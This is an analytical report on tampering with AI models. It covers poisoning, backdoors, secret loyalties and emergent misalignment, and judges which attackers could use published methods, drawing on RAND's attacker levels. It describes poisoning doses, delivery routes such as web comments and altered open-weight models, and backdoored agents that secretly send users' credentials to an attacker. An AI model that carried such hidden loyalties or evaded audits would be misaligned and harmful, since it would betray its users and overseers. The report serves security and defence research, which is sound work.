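# Attacker capability taxonomies and the threat of AI model tampering

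## What is model tampering, and why grade the attackers?

Model tampering is an unauthorised change to an AI model's weights, training data or training process that alters how the model behaves. An attacker might want the model to write insecure code for certain customers, drop its safety rules for anyone who types a password, or slant its advice towards one government. Researchers have published working methods for making models behave in these ways, mostly so that they and others can practise finding and removing such behaviour. Each method raises the question of who could use it in a real attack. Security specialists have several schemes for describing attackers, and the answer depends a good deal on which scheme one picks.

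### How training sets a model's behaviour

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Numbers called weights record the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the model makes mistakes, and after enough adjustments the model can write fluent English or working code. The model's behaviour is stored in the weights rather than written by hand, so a person who can change the weights or the training data can change the behaviour.

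Pre-training comes first and needs the most computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but still needs refining. Post-training is further training that prepares the base model for use, and it takes less computing power but a lot of human labour.

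Fine-tuning, one of the main tools of post-training, means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of medical scans. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but fine-tuning can be very cheap. Researchers have tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model's output. Few attackers could pay for pre-training, but most do not need to because someone else has already done it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and retrain it, whereas users of a closed model can only send it requests through the developer's service.

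### Kinds of tampering

Most known ways to tamper with a model involve its training data. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in that data to change what the model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes it from "model poisoning", in which the attacker directly controls the model and its parameters.

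*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats poisoned data as the main danger and describes a trade-off for attackers between the stages of training. Pre-training data comes largely from the public internet, so an outsider can plant material there without breaking into anything, but can't control whether the developer's filters remove it or whether it affects the model as intended. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually has to be an insider or recruit one, but an insider can study the filters.

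A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase or some feature of the setting in which the model is working. Testers who never encounter the trigger see an ordinary model, but the attack works only if the trigger appears once the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues note that, in the literature on predictive systems such as image classifiers, backdoors are the only attacks that require control over data both at training and at use. Banerjee points out that a trigger that occurs in more places reaches more victims but is also more likely to be found before release.

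A secret loyalty is a trained-in, concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. Writers differ on how to distinguish it from a backdoor. The "sophisticated secret loyalties" that worry Banerjee and Aarne most need no trigger, and the model schemes on the attacker's behalf across many situations. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define the term more widely, to cover any model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. They classify a loyalty as broad or narrow both in the conditions that activate it and in the actions the model can take. A loyalty that is narrow in both respects is roughly a backdoor that serves a specific actor. The wider definition is more useful for judging attackers, because researchers have already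 trained narrow loyalties into open-weight models, and these went undetected in audits where the auditors could only question the model from outside. It is not yet known whether current methods can produce broad loyalties.

Some tampering is much easier to detect. An attacker can make a model worse at its job, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage, or give it a political slant that shows in every relevant answer. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage, and evaluators can find the slant by asking about politics often enough.

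The word "unauthorised" could exclude secret changes made by people who have permission to make them. A chief executive, for example, may be allowed to override every security control in the company, and could use that power to give a model a loyalty that nobody else knows about. Banerjee and Aarne count "secret or unauthorized modifications" as breaches, so on their wording the executive would be tampering despite having permission.

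### Altering a model and stealing one

A system's confidentiality is intact if nobody has read or stolen it without permission, and its integrity is intact if nobody has altered it without permission. Suppose a company sells an accounting program. A thief who copies the source code breaches the program's confidentiality, but it still works correctly for customers. An intruder who alters one line of the next update breaches its integrity, and every customer who installs the update runs the intruder's version.

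AI security has given more attention to theft than to tampering. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, examines what it would take to keep a developer's weights from various attackers. Theft matters because a thief who has the weights has the product of the developer's whole investment in data, computing power and research. But Banerjee argues that a developer could protect its weights perfectly from theft and still release a model that someone had altered. In his view, no framework comparable with RAND's exists for integrity.

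His argument is sound about the mechanics. A thief has to move the weights out of the company, and controls on outgoing data might catch that. Those controls can't catch someone who poisons public web pages, because that attacker never enters the company's systems. Open-weight models are an even clearer case. Their weights are already public, so there is nothing to steal, but a person can still alter a copy and pass it off as the original.

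Attacks on integrity also have precedents outside AI. Banerjee cites Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed Iranian centrifuges by changing how they ran while showing their operators normal readings. He adds that the public record probably understates how often states carry out such attacks, since victims prefer not to disclose them and attackers have no reason to.

The accounting comparison doesn't extend to detection. An engineer can compare two versions of a program and read the line that changed, but poisoned data leaves no such line, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, because the change is part of what the model has learned. Cruder methods are easier to detect. Adding random noise to the weights raises the model's error sharply above that of earlier saved copies, and swapping the file for a different model changes its checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents). A checksum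 doesn't protect against poisoned data, though, because the developer computes it from a model that is already poisoned.

### Why researchers build misaligned models

Misalignment construction means deliberately training a model to have a harmful aim or behaviour, usually to study it. The resulting model is called a "model organism", a term from biology. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic likened the work to mouse studies, in which scientists produce a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

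In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), researchers at Anthropic argued for deliberately building deceptive models to study. They saw almost no strong empirical evidence at the time on whether AI systems would deceive the people training them. Waiting for such evidence looked unpromising, because a model that deceived well would also pass the tests meant to expose it. A researcher who has built the deception in knows it is there, and can check whether a detection method finds it and whether further training removes it. The researchers also had a political motive. Scientific consensus about ozone damage had helped governments agree on a treaty, and the researchers hoped that clear demonstrations would do something similar for AI if the risks turned out to be real.

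Scientists normally publish their methods with their results, and researchers in this field have an additional reason to do so. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that conclusions drawn from model organisms about the inner workings of models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. A reader who doesn't know the recipe can't tell whether a result concerns deception in general or a quirk of one training run. Other researchers also reuse published constructions as test cases. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which studies whether one family of training methods amplifies or suppresses bad behaviour, uses four kinds of model organism. One of them draws on the discovery by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning on a narrow task can produce broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment.

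Deliberately building a misaligned model for research and tampering with a model can be the same technical work. The difference is whether the work was permitted and disclosed, which the weights don't show. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the 2023 proposal for this kind of research, paid little attention to the overlap. It described the danger as small so long as nobody released the models publicly, partly because that year's models were not capable enough to cause serious harm. That reason has weakened as models have improved. The paper answers several objections about harm from the models themselves and about whether the science would work, but it does not address the risk that a stranger could read the method and repeat it on another model.

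The proposal grades demonstrations of misbehaviour by realism. Directly training a model to misbehave ranks lowest because it proves only that the behaviour is possible, and scientists want to know whether it would arise by itself in normal training. Attackers have an easier job in this respect because they don't need the behaviour to arise naturally.

People who work on secret loyalties have discussed the problem more openly. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of their paper, Kwon and colleagues call for model organisms as shared infrastructure, with standards for responsible disclosure. A reader replied that this looked very dual-use, meaning it could help attackers as well as defenders. One of the team, speaking only for themselves, agreed and suggested a compromise in which researchers build the models and publish the test results, but not how to make the models. If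 Szablewski and colleagues are right about recipes, outsiders would then have to take an important part of the experiment on trust. How much safety this adds depends on how many attackers lack only the recipe. Many will lack other things, such as access to a model that anybody uses.

### Three ways to describe an attacker

RAND's operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, rank attacking operations by their resources, including people, skill, time and money. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, describes attackers by the tactics and techniques they use against AI systems. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the academic study of attacks on learning systems, classify attackers by their knowledge of the model and their control over it, using "white-box" for full knowledge and "black-box" for little or none.

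An attacker can be strong by one of these descriptions and weak by another. A well-funded intelligence service may know nothing about the internals of a closed model, while a student can inspect every weight of a model that is free to download.

An attacker taxonomy is most immediately useful for choosing defences. A developer needs filters and records of where its data came from to guard against strangers planting text on the web, but if it is worried about its own staff, it needs access controls and logs that nobody can edit, which don't stop planted text. Few organisations can afford every protection at full strength, so most have to decide which attackers to plan for.

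Researchers deciding what to publish have a similar problem. They need to estimate uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success that a publication or tool provides. An intelligence service with its own machine-learning staff could probably work out a method unaided, so a paper would help it little. Someone who can't train a model may also gain little. The paper would be most useful to attackers who have nearly everything except the method, and researchers can identify them only if their description of attackers shows what each kind lacks.

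A taxonomy also lets people state their assumptions in a form that others can check. Another team can test, under controlled conditions, the claim that someone with no inside access who can edit public web pages could carry out an attack, but the claim that "a sophisticated actor" could do it is close to untestable. RAND wanted a shared language of this kind for AI developers and policymakers. Vassilev and colleagues wanted one for machine-learning researchers and security specialists, who still use different basic terms. For example, the machine-learning literature uses "privacy" for much of what security specialists call "confidentiality".

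## What must an attacker have to use a published method?

Researchers who publish a way of making a model misbehave usually test it on an open-weight model they have downloaded or a small one they have trained. A reader who follows the method ends up with a misaligned model on their own machine, but doesn't change the models other people use.

To harm other people, an attacker must get the altered model into a system those people use, or get poisoned data into the training of a model they will use later. This can be much harder than making the model or the data, and it requires different resources, such as a stolen password, a job at an AI company, or an account whose uploads other people trust.

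### The five requirements

A tampering attack needs access, machine-learning skill, resources, delivery to a victim, and a way to benefit from the changed behaviour.

Access means being able to change a model's weights, training data or training process. It ranges from full control over a downloaded copy to control over a few of the billions of documents in the training data. Machine-learning skill covers preparing the data, running the training and checking that the model does what the attacker wanted. Resources are money, time, computing power and data.

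Delivery means that victims end up using the altered model. The change has to survive whatever the developer does after the attacker finishes, which may include filtering the data, training the model further and testing it.

An attacker needs a way to benefit from tampering with a model. This requirement is easy to overlook because researchers can demonstrate a method without one. An attacker who wants passwords must have some way to receive them, and one who relies on a backdoor needs its trigger to appear in the model's input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a hidden behaviour may do nothing if the model has no authority to act. Even a tampered model can't send data to anyone if its machine is cut off from the network.

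Access, skill and resources are enough to build a misaligned model, but an attack needs all five. These can come from more than one person. In one of Matsuoka's scenarios, the person who triggers a hidden rule may not be the person who planted it.

### What the main constructions took

The best-known construction is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned backdoors into language models, and ordinary safety training afterward failed to remove them. The main lesson for defenders was that they can't count on later safety training to undo tampering. An attacker must control a model's post-training to use the method, which Banerjee and Aarne call simple for someone with that access.

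Emergent misalignment requires less access. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and it began to express hostile views on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with 5,400 training examples. On open-weight models they trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The effect returned in GPT-4o but appeared consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Schreiber and Goldstein also note that Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of about 20% on eight questions they had picked afterwards, but 6% on the 48 they had fixed in advance.

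Later work suggests that an attacker does not need a very large model. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models and showed that a single adapter of the smallest possible kind could be enough to cause it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, also trained only adapters, and misaligned open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with 4,100 examples.

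The most likely reason for the disagreement is the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein's main experiments used insecure code, whereas Askin and colleagues used harmful answers to questions about medicine, finance and sport. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work in which medical data had a stronger effect than code. The size threshold is therefore probably specific to the insecure-code experiment rather than a general barrier. Researchers made the narrow secret loyalties of 2026 in broadly the same way, by fine-tuning open-weight models.

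So resources may not be much of an obstacle for someone working on a private copy. But emergent misalignment is a crude method of attack, because a model that talks openly about harming people will alarm the first tester who chats with it, and its owner has little control over what it does.

Inductive backdoors, which Betley and colleagues described in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, are harder to find in the training data. As Banerjee and Aarne explain, the model learns both the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from its examples, so neither has to appear in them. An attacker still has to control some training data. The method could help an attacker whose data someone else will inspect, but it makes no difference to one who trains a private copy without oversight.

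### The arithmetic of 250 documents

Many attackers would control only a small part of a model's training data, so whether they could poison the model depends on how much poisoned data they need. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor was simple: the model produced gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than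 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, except in some runs where they varied the amount. The 600-million-parameter model was therefore trained on 12 billion tokens, of which the poison made up 0.0035%. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the share fell to 0.00016%, about one token in 620,000. If the attack had required 0.1% of that larger dataset, the attacker would have needed 260 million poisoned tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

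Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the effect of a given number of poisoned ones. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

The result undercuts the idea that the quantity of clean data alone protects a model, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough to poison a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight model that Schreiber and Goldstein retrained had 671 billion. People have since read more into the figure of 250 than the experiment supports. Banerjee and Aarne, for instance, take it to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models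 of any size.

The behaviours were also simple. Besides gibberish, Souly and colleagues tested switching from English to German and, in fine-tuning, complying with harmful requests. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a general hidden aim probably needs more, because the model must learn whose interests to serve, what would advance them, and how to apply this in new situations. Nobody knows how much more. Work on inductive backdoors is a reason not to assume it would take much more, since models sometimes pick up surprisingly broad goals from limited data.

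Souly and colleagues started with the poison already in the dataset and did not put the pre-trained models through realistic post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their experiment measured how much poison a model must be trained on to learn a simple backdoor, which is one part of an attack.

### Poisoning an agent, and reaching the dataset

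Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor, meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They also included post-training, using clean data to turn each model into an agent.

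It survived, and the largest agent produced the harmful command on 92.7% of test prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. The rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one. Ordinary tests of ability showed nothing wrong.

Those figures are for a trigger that appears in the victim's own work, so the attacker doesn't have to place it there. With a trigger that the attacker must deliver to the agent, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. This affects the benefit requirement, because an attacker who relies on such a trigger needs a way to reach the victim again after the model is in use.

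The strong result also took far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses with the weaker trigger. At the lowest dose, 2,500 documents, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The main experiments used 200 times that share of the data, or about 500,000 documents if they were the same length. Hu and colleagues did not try small doses with the stronger trigger, so the minimum number of documents it needs is unknown. They also did not test frontier-sized models, or harmful behaviour that adapts to the situation instead of repeating a fixed command.

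Planted documents also have to get into the dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this would happen to text that an outsider adds to public comment sections. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and simulated the comments to avoid posting on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections. Of the simulated comments on those pages, 71.9% remained after the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to discard low-quality text. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would get into the dataset on about 0.13% of the sampled pages.

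At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting. But to get 500,000 documents in, roughly the number behind the strong result on agents, the attacker would need well over 300 million pages. The rate comes from one open set of filters, and a company's private filters may be stricter or looser.

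Graf and colleagues also found that post-training removed most of the effect in their larger models. They poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a competitor. In the largest, 0.1% poison raised that preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Smaller models kept more of the effect. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with larger models keeping the backdoor better. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different post-training, and neither came close to frontier scale, so neither trend is a safe guide to the models most people use.

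### Where an attacker can stand

An outsider who plants text on public web pages may need very little money. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public dataset of captioned images, for about $60. Getting the text into a model is harder, because the outsider can't control the filters, choose whose model will train on the text, or learn whether the attack worked until that model is released. At least one person, a security researcher who targeted the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, has reportedly succeeded.

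An attacker who publishes an altered open-weight model has full control of the training. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on agents of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Once triggered, the agents sent the user's login credentials to the attacker on at least 99.6% of requests, and in the main tests the agents' replies never mentioned it. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' work, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

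The publisher also has a delivery problem, which is getting people to choose the altered model over the others on offer. Pallakonda and colleagues argue that users choose largely by benchmark scores. Their altered 8-billion-parameter model scored almost the same as the original, but their smaller one scored about six points lower than its original. Even with good scores, an unknown publisher may attract few users who are worth robbing. Matsuoka extends the list of possible tamperers to people who publish adapters, merged models or compressed copies, and to any distribution service that an attacker has compromised. A popular service would already have many users.

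Banerjee and Aarne doubt that criminals who want money would bother with tampering, because ransomware and ordinary data theft pay better for less effort. That argument is reasonable for the frontier systems they were writing about, but weaker for an agent that runs on the victim's own machine. *SilentCall* describes an attack with a fairly direct way to profit, since a thief can sell or use credentials however they were stolen.

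A fine-tuning customer pays to train a company's model through an online service and may never see the weights. The provider supplies the computing power, which removes most of the resource problem, even for models too large for most people to run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained four models on insecure code, using OpenAI's service for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and a service called Tinker for Qwen models of 235 and 397 billion parameters. Alignment scores fell in all four. The choice of closed models is limited, however. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, that was the largest frontier model OpenAI's public service offered for fine-tuning.

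The customer's obstacle is also getting the altered model to other people, because fine-tuning produces a separate version for the customer and leaves the original unchanged for everyone else. The customer could build a product on the altered version, but would then have to attract users, much as a publisher does.

Suppliers of training data are better placed, because the developer itself adds their data to the training set. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied the practicalities of this less than those of poisoning the web. Small amounts of poisoned data can have some effect. *PoisonForge* (2026) used about 10 poisoned examples in a set of roughly 1,000 to give models of 7 to 9 billion parameters narrow biases. On one task, the average success rate ranged from 16%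 to 67%, depending on the model and the form of the poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that 100 poisoned examples had a similar effect as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, although that attack was meant to extract other people's data, not to misalign the model.

A supplier is most likely to lack skill, or more exactly the opportunity to use it. The poison has to pass inspection and then work in a model the supplier can't test, alongside data the supplier hasn't seen. Near the minimum dose, success also depends heavily on luck. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' comparisons, four runs differed only in their random starting conditions and looked almost identical by the usual measure of training progress, yet the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A publisher who gets a bad run can train again, but a supplier may never find out.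 Inspection can also fail. Banerjee and Aarne cite *Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov and colleagues, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

An employee who works on training has the access and the skill, and the company provides the computing power and the customers. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, since they worry more about strangers than about colleagues. The hardest requirement for the employee to meet is a benefit worth the risk of prosecution. An employee with a grievance may want only to cause damage, but one who wants money needs somebody to pay for the altered model's behaviour, such as a foreign intelligence service that recruits the employee. The benefit is more obvious for a chief executive, since a secretly loyal model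 could promote the executive's interests at enormous scale. But executives seldom run the training themselves, so they may need help from engineers who could refuse or tell others.

An intruder with write access to a developer's systems can alter files as well as read them. Getting that access, and keeping it for long enough to matter, is the hardest requirement. The other requirements depend largely on which files the intruder can reach. Banerjee and Aarne worry about model swaps, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. The substitute would have to perform like the original to pass unnoticed, so the intruder would probably need to steal the developer's weights first and have enough computing power to retrain them. An intruder who can write to the post-training data needs neither the stolen weights nor the computing power, because the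 developer will train the model on the altered data.

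## What do RAND's five attacker levels measure?

RAND's operational capacity levels measure the people, skill, time, money and equipment an attacker can put into one operation against an AI company. RAND created them for its 2024 study of how developers could protect their model weights from theft. They suit intruders and insiders fairly well, because someone who wants to alter a model inside a company has to get in much as a thief does. They are a poor fit for attackers who poison public web pages or publish altered models.

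### The five levels

Each definition describes a typical operation, and the level covers anything of roughly that capability or less.

| Level | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None |
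| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None |
| OC3: insiders | Not specified | Much less than the syndicate | Not specified | Much less than the syndicate | Much less than the syndicate | Significant, such as that of a senior researcher |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several professions, such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Not specified |
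| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | As OC4, but years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades, plus the same state resources | State-level access developed over decades |

The levels' names are only illustrative, and the definitions take precedence. RAND grades operations, so one organisation can appear at several levels. For example, a capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it runs a low-priority attack. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the most capable states' few top-priority operations.

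The budget covers only what an attacker spends on the specific operation, not what the attacker already owns. RAND gives the example of a $500,000 exploit that runs code on someone's computer through the Chrome browser. Buying one would use up half of a crime group's OC3 budget, but a state agency that had already developed one could reuse it for much less. RAND therefore warns that the full price of an attack is a poor guide to what states can do.

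Each level includes the capacities of all those below it. RAND combined funding, expertise, staff numbers, infrastructure and prior access into a single scale, and it acknowledges the limitations of this simplification. The scale works as long as attackers who have more of one of these factors also have more of the others.

Insiders don't fit that pattern, because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND put the two together in OC3 because a company has to invest about as much to defend against one as the other, even though the measures overlap only partly. RAND's recommended defences for that level combine both sets.

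That makes sense for a company drawing up a security budget. It is less helpful for judging a tampering attack, because "OC3" could mean ten hackers with a million dollars or one researcher with a password, and the researcher is much closer to being able to change a model. The cumulative rule also implies that any OC4 operation can do whatever an insider can, but an intelligence service can do that only after it recruits an insider or gains the same access another way.

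### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were security specialists from government and industry, independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND used the interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning ways of getting closer to a company's weights. They range from guessing passwords to a military takeover. RAND looked for a successful real-world case of each one. Where it found none, it kept the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought such attacks likely to emerge, or if several of them knew of cases that had never become public.

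The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was at each level, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. RAND showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore RAND's judgement of where expert opinion centred, rather than a calculated average.

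These four vectors come closest to tampering:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning supply chain compromise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Third-party code and infrastructure | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Supply chain compromise means deliberately corrupting the machine-learning components that a company relies on. Third-party code is outside software that the company builds into its own. In candidate placement, the attacker trains someone to be a strong applicant for a sensitive job at the company. An amateur is unlikely to succeed at any of the four attacks. A crime syndicate has a good chance of corrupting a supplier's code or bribing an employee, but by these scores, only a state is likely to succeed at candidate placement.

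The scores in these four rows are also among the less certain, because all four rows belong to categories where RAND's experts either disagreed or were unsure. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on supply chains and on human intelligence, the category that includes bribery and planted employees. They agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI, such as machine-learning supply chain compromise, was very uncertain. They also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels. The public record is of limited help at those two levels, since many of the national security experts said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

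RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop operations of the matching capacity. A defence against a vector generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Third-party code scores 2 at OC2, so defences against it start at SL2, while those against planted employees start at SL4. In the full table, nine of the 38 vectors score above 1 only for attackers above OC3, although RAND's text counts eight. RAND then adjusted the lists of defences in discussion with the experts.

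RAND's levels do not account for insiders until SL3, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A company could therefore meet SL2 and still have few defences designed to stop an employee from altering its training data.

### One attempt, and many

Each score describes one operation against an average technology company that has only the most widely available protections, equivalent to SL1. Attackers should do worse against a company with stronger security.

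An attack also counts as a success if it takes the attacker one real step towards the weights, even if several more remain. Suppose a theft requires three steps, each with a 70% chance of success once the attacker has completed the one before. The theft then has about a 34% chance of success (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). So a score of 4 for bribery at OC3 doesn't mean that a crime syndicate would probably get the weights, let alone that it could deliver an altered model to customers.

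Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. RAND notes that if many operations of the same level take place, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score suggests, and elementary probability shows by how much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n attempts fail. A p of 0.02 falls well inside the band for a score of 1. At that value, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 35th attempt.

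A score of 1 covers a wide range of probabilities, and this result depends heavily on where p falls in that range. If p is 0.001, 100 attempts give only about a 10% chance of at least one success, while if p is 0.2, ten attempts give 89%. RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible" when it assigns defences to security levels, which is reasonable for a single operation but could leave a company exposed to an attack that many people try.

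The formula assumes that the result of each attempt is independent of the others. This is roughly right if 100 unconnected attackers each choose a different company, but it can be badly wrong if they all choose the same one. Suppose one company in 50 has a flaw that any attacker would find. The first attempt on a randomly chosen company has a 2% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is also 2%, because every attempt on a company without the flaw fails. Most real cases probably lie between full independence and this example. Attackers may also learn from failures, and a company that notices a failed attempt may improve its defences.

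Independence would be a poor assumption for poisoned web pages, because one developer's filters screen all of them, and a filter that catches one planted text will probably catch others like it. An attacker who posts the same text a thousand times has made far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

Operational capacity levels don't measure how many attacks to expect, so a developer has to estimate that separately. Amateurs rank lowest, but they presumably far outnumber intelligence services, so a ranking by capacity alone could understate the danger they pose.

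### A study of theft

RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of a frontier model's weights. It acknowledges that protecting a model's integrity also matters but leaves this out of scope. RAND also left training data poisoning off its list of attack vectors, reasoning that it is less likely to be part of a theft. That makes sense for a study of theft, but it means that none of the scores covers poisoning, which Banerjee and Aarne regard as the main danger in tampering.

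RAND's reasons for concentrating on weights also show why its conclusions don't automatically apply to tampering. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. Most users don't need to read the weights in full, so a company can put them behind interfaces that make copying difficult. Training data is harder to protect because, as RAND points out, developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. RAND treated this difficulty as a reason to start with the weights, but it also makes the data easier to tamper with.

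Poisoning a model can also involve far less data than stealing its weights. At RAND's conversion rate of three words to every four tokens, the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment come to about 315,000 words, the length of a few novels. One SL4 defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. This would seriously delay a thief copying terabytes, but it wouldn't affect a few hundred thousand words being added to the training data.

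The study also excludes open-weight models because RAND sees no value in securing specific copies of a model once its developer has released it publicly, but that reasoning applies only to theft, not to tampering.

### What carries over to tampering

The parts about getting into a company carry over best from theft to tampering, because a tamperer would use the same methods and need much the same skills as a thief, at least until they reach their target systems. RAND scores social engineering (tricking employees into helping) at 3 even for amateurs (OC1) and at 5 from OC3 upwards. The score for expanding illegitimate access once inside rises from 2 at OC1 to 5 at OC3. On the target systems, a thief needs permission to read files while a tamperer needs permission to change them, and a company may give these permissions to different people.

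Several SL3 defences would also hinder tampering. They include approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, frequent checks of systems against a trusted configuration, and a programme for detecting insider threats. The configuration checks are the least useful against tampering because, like checksums, they don't reveal poisoned data.

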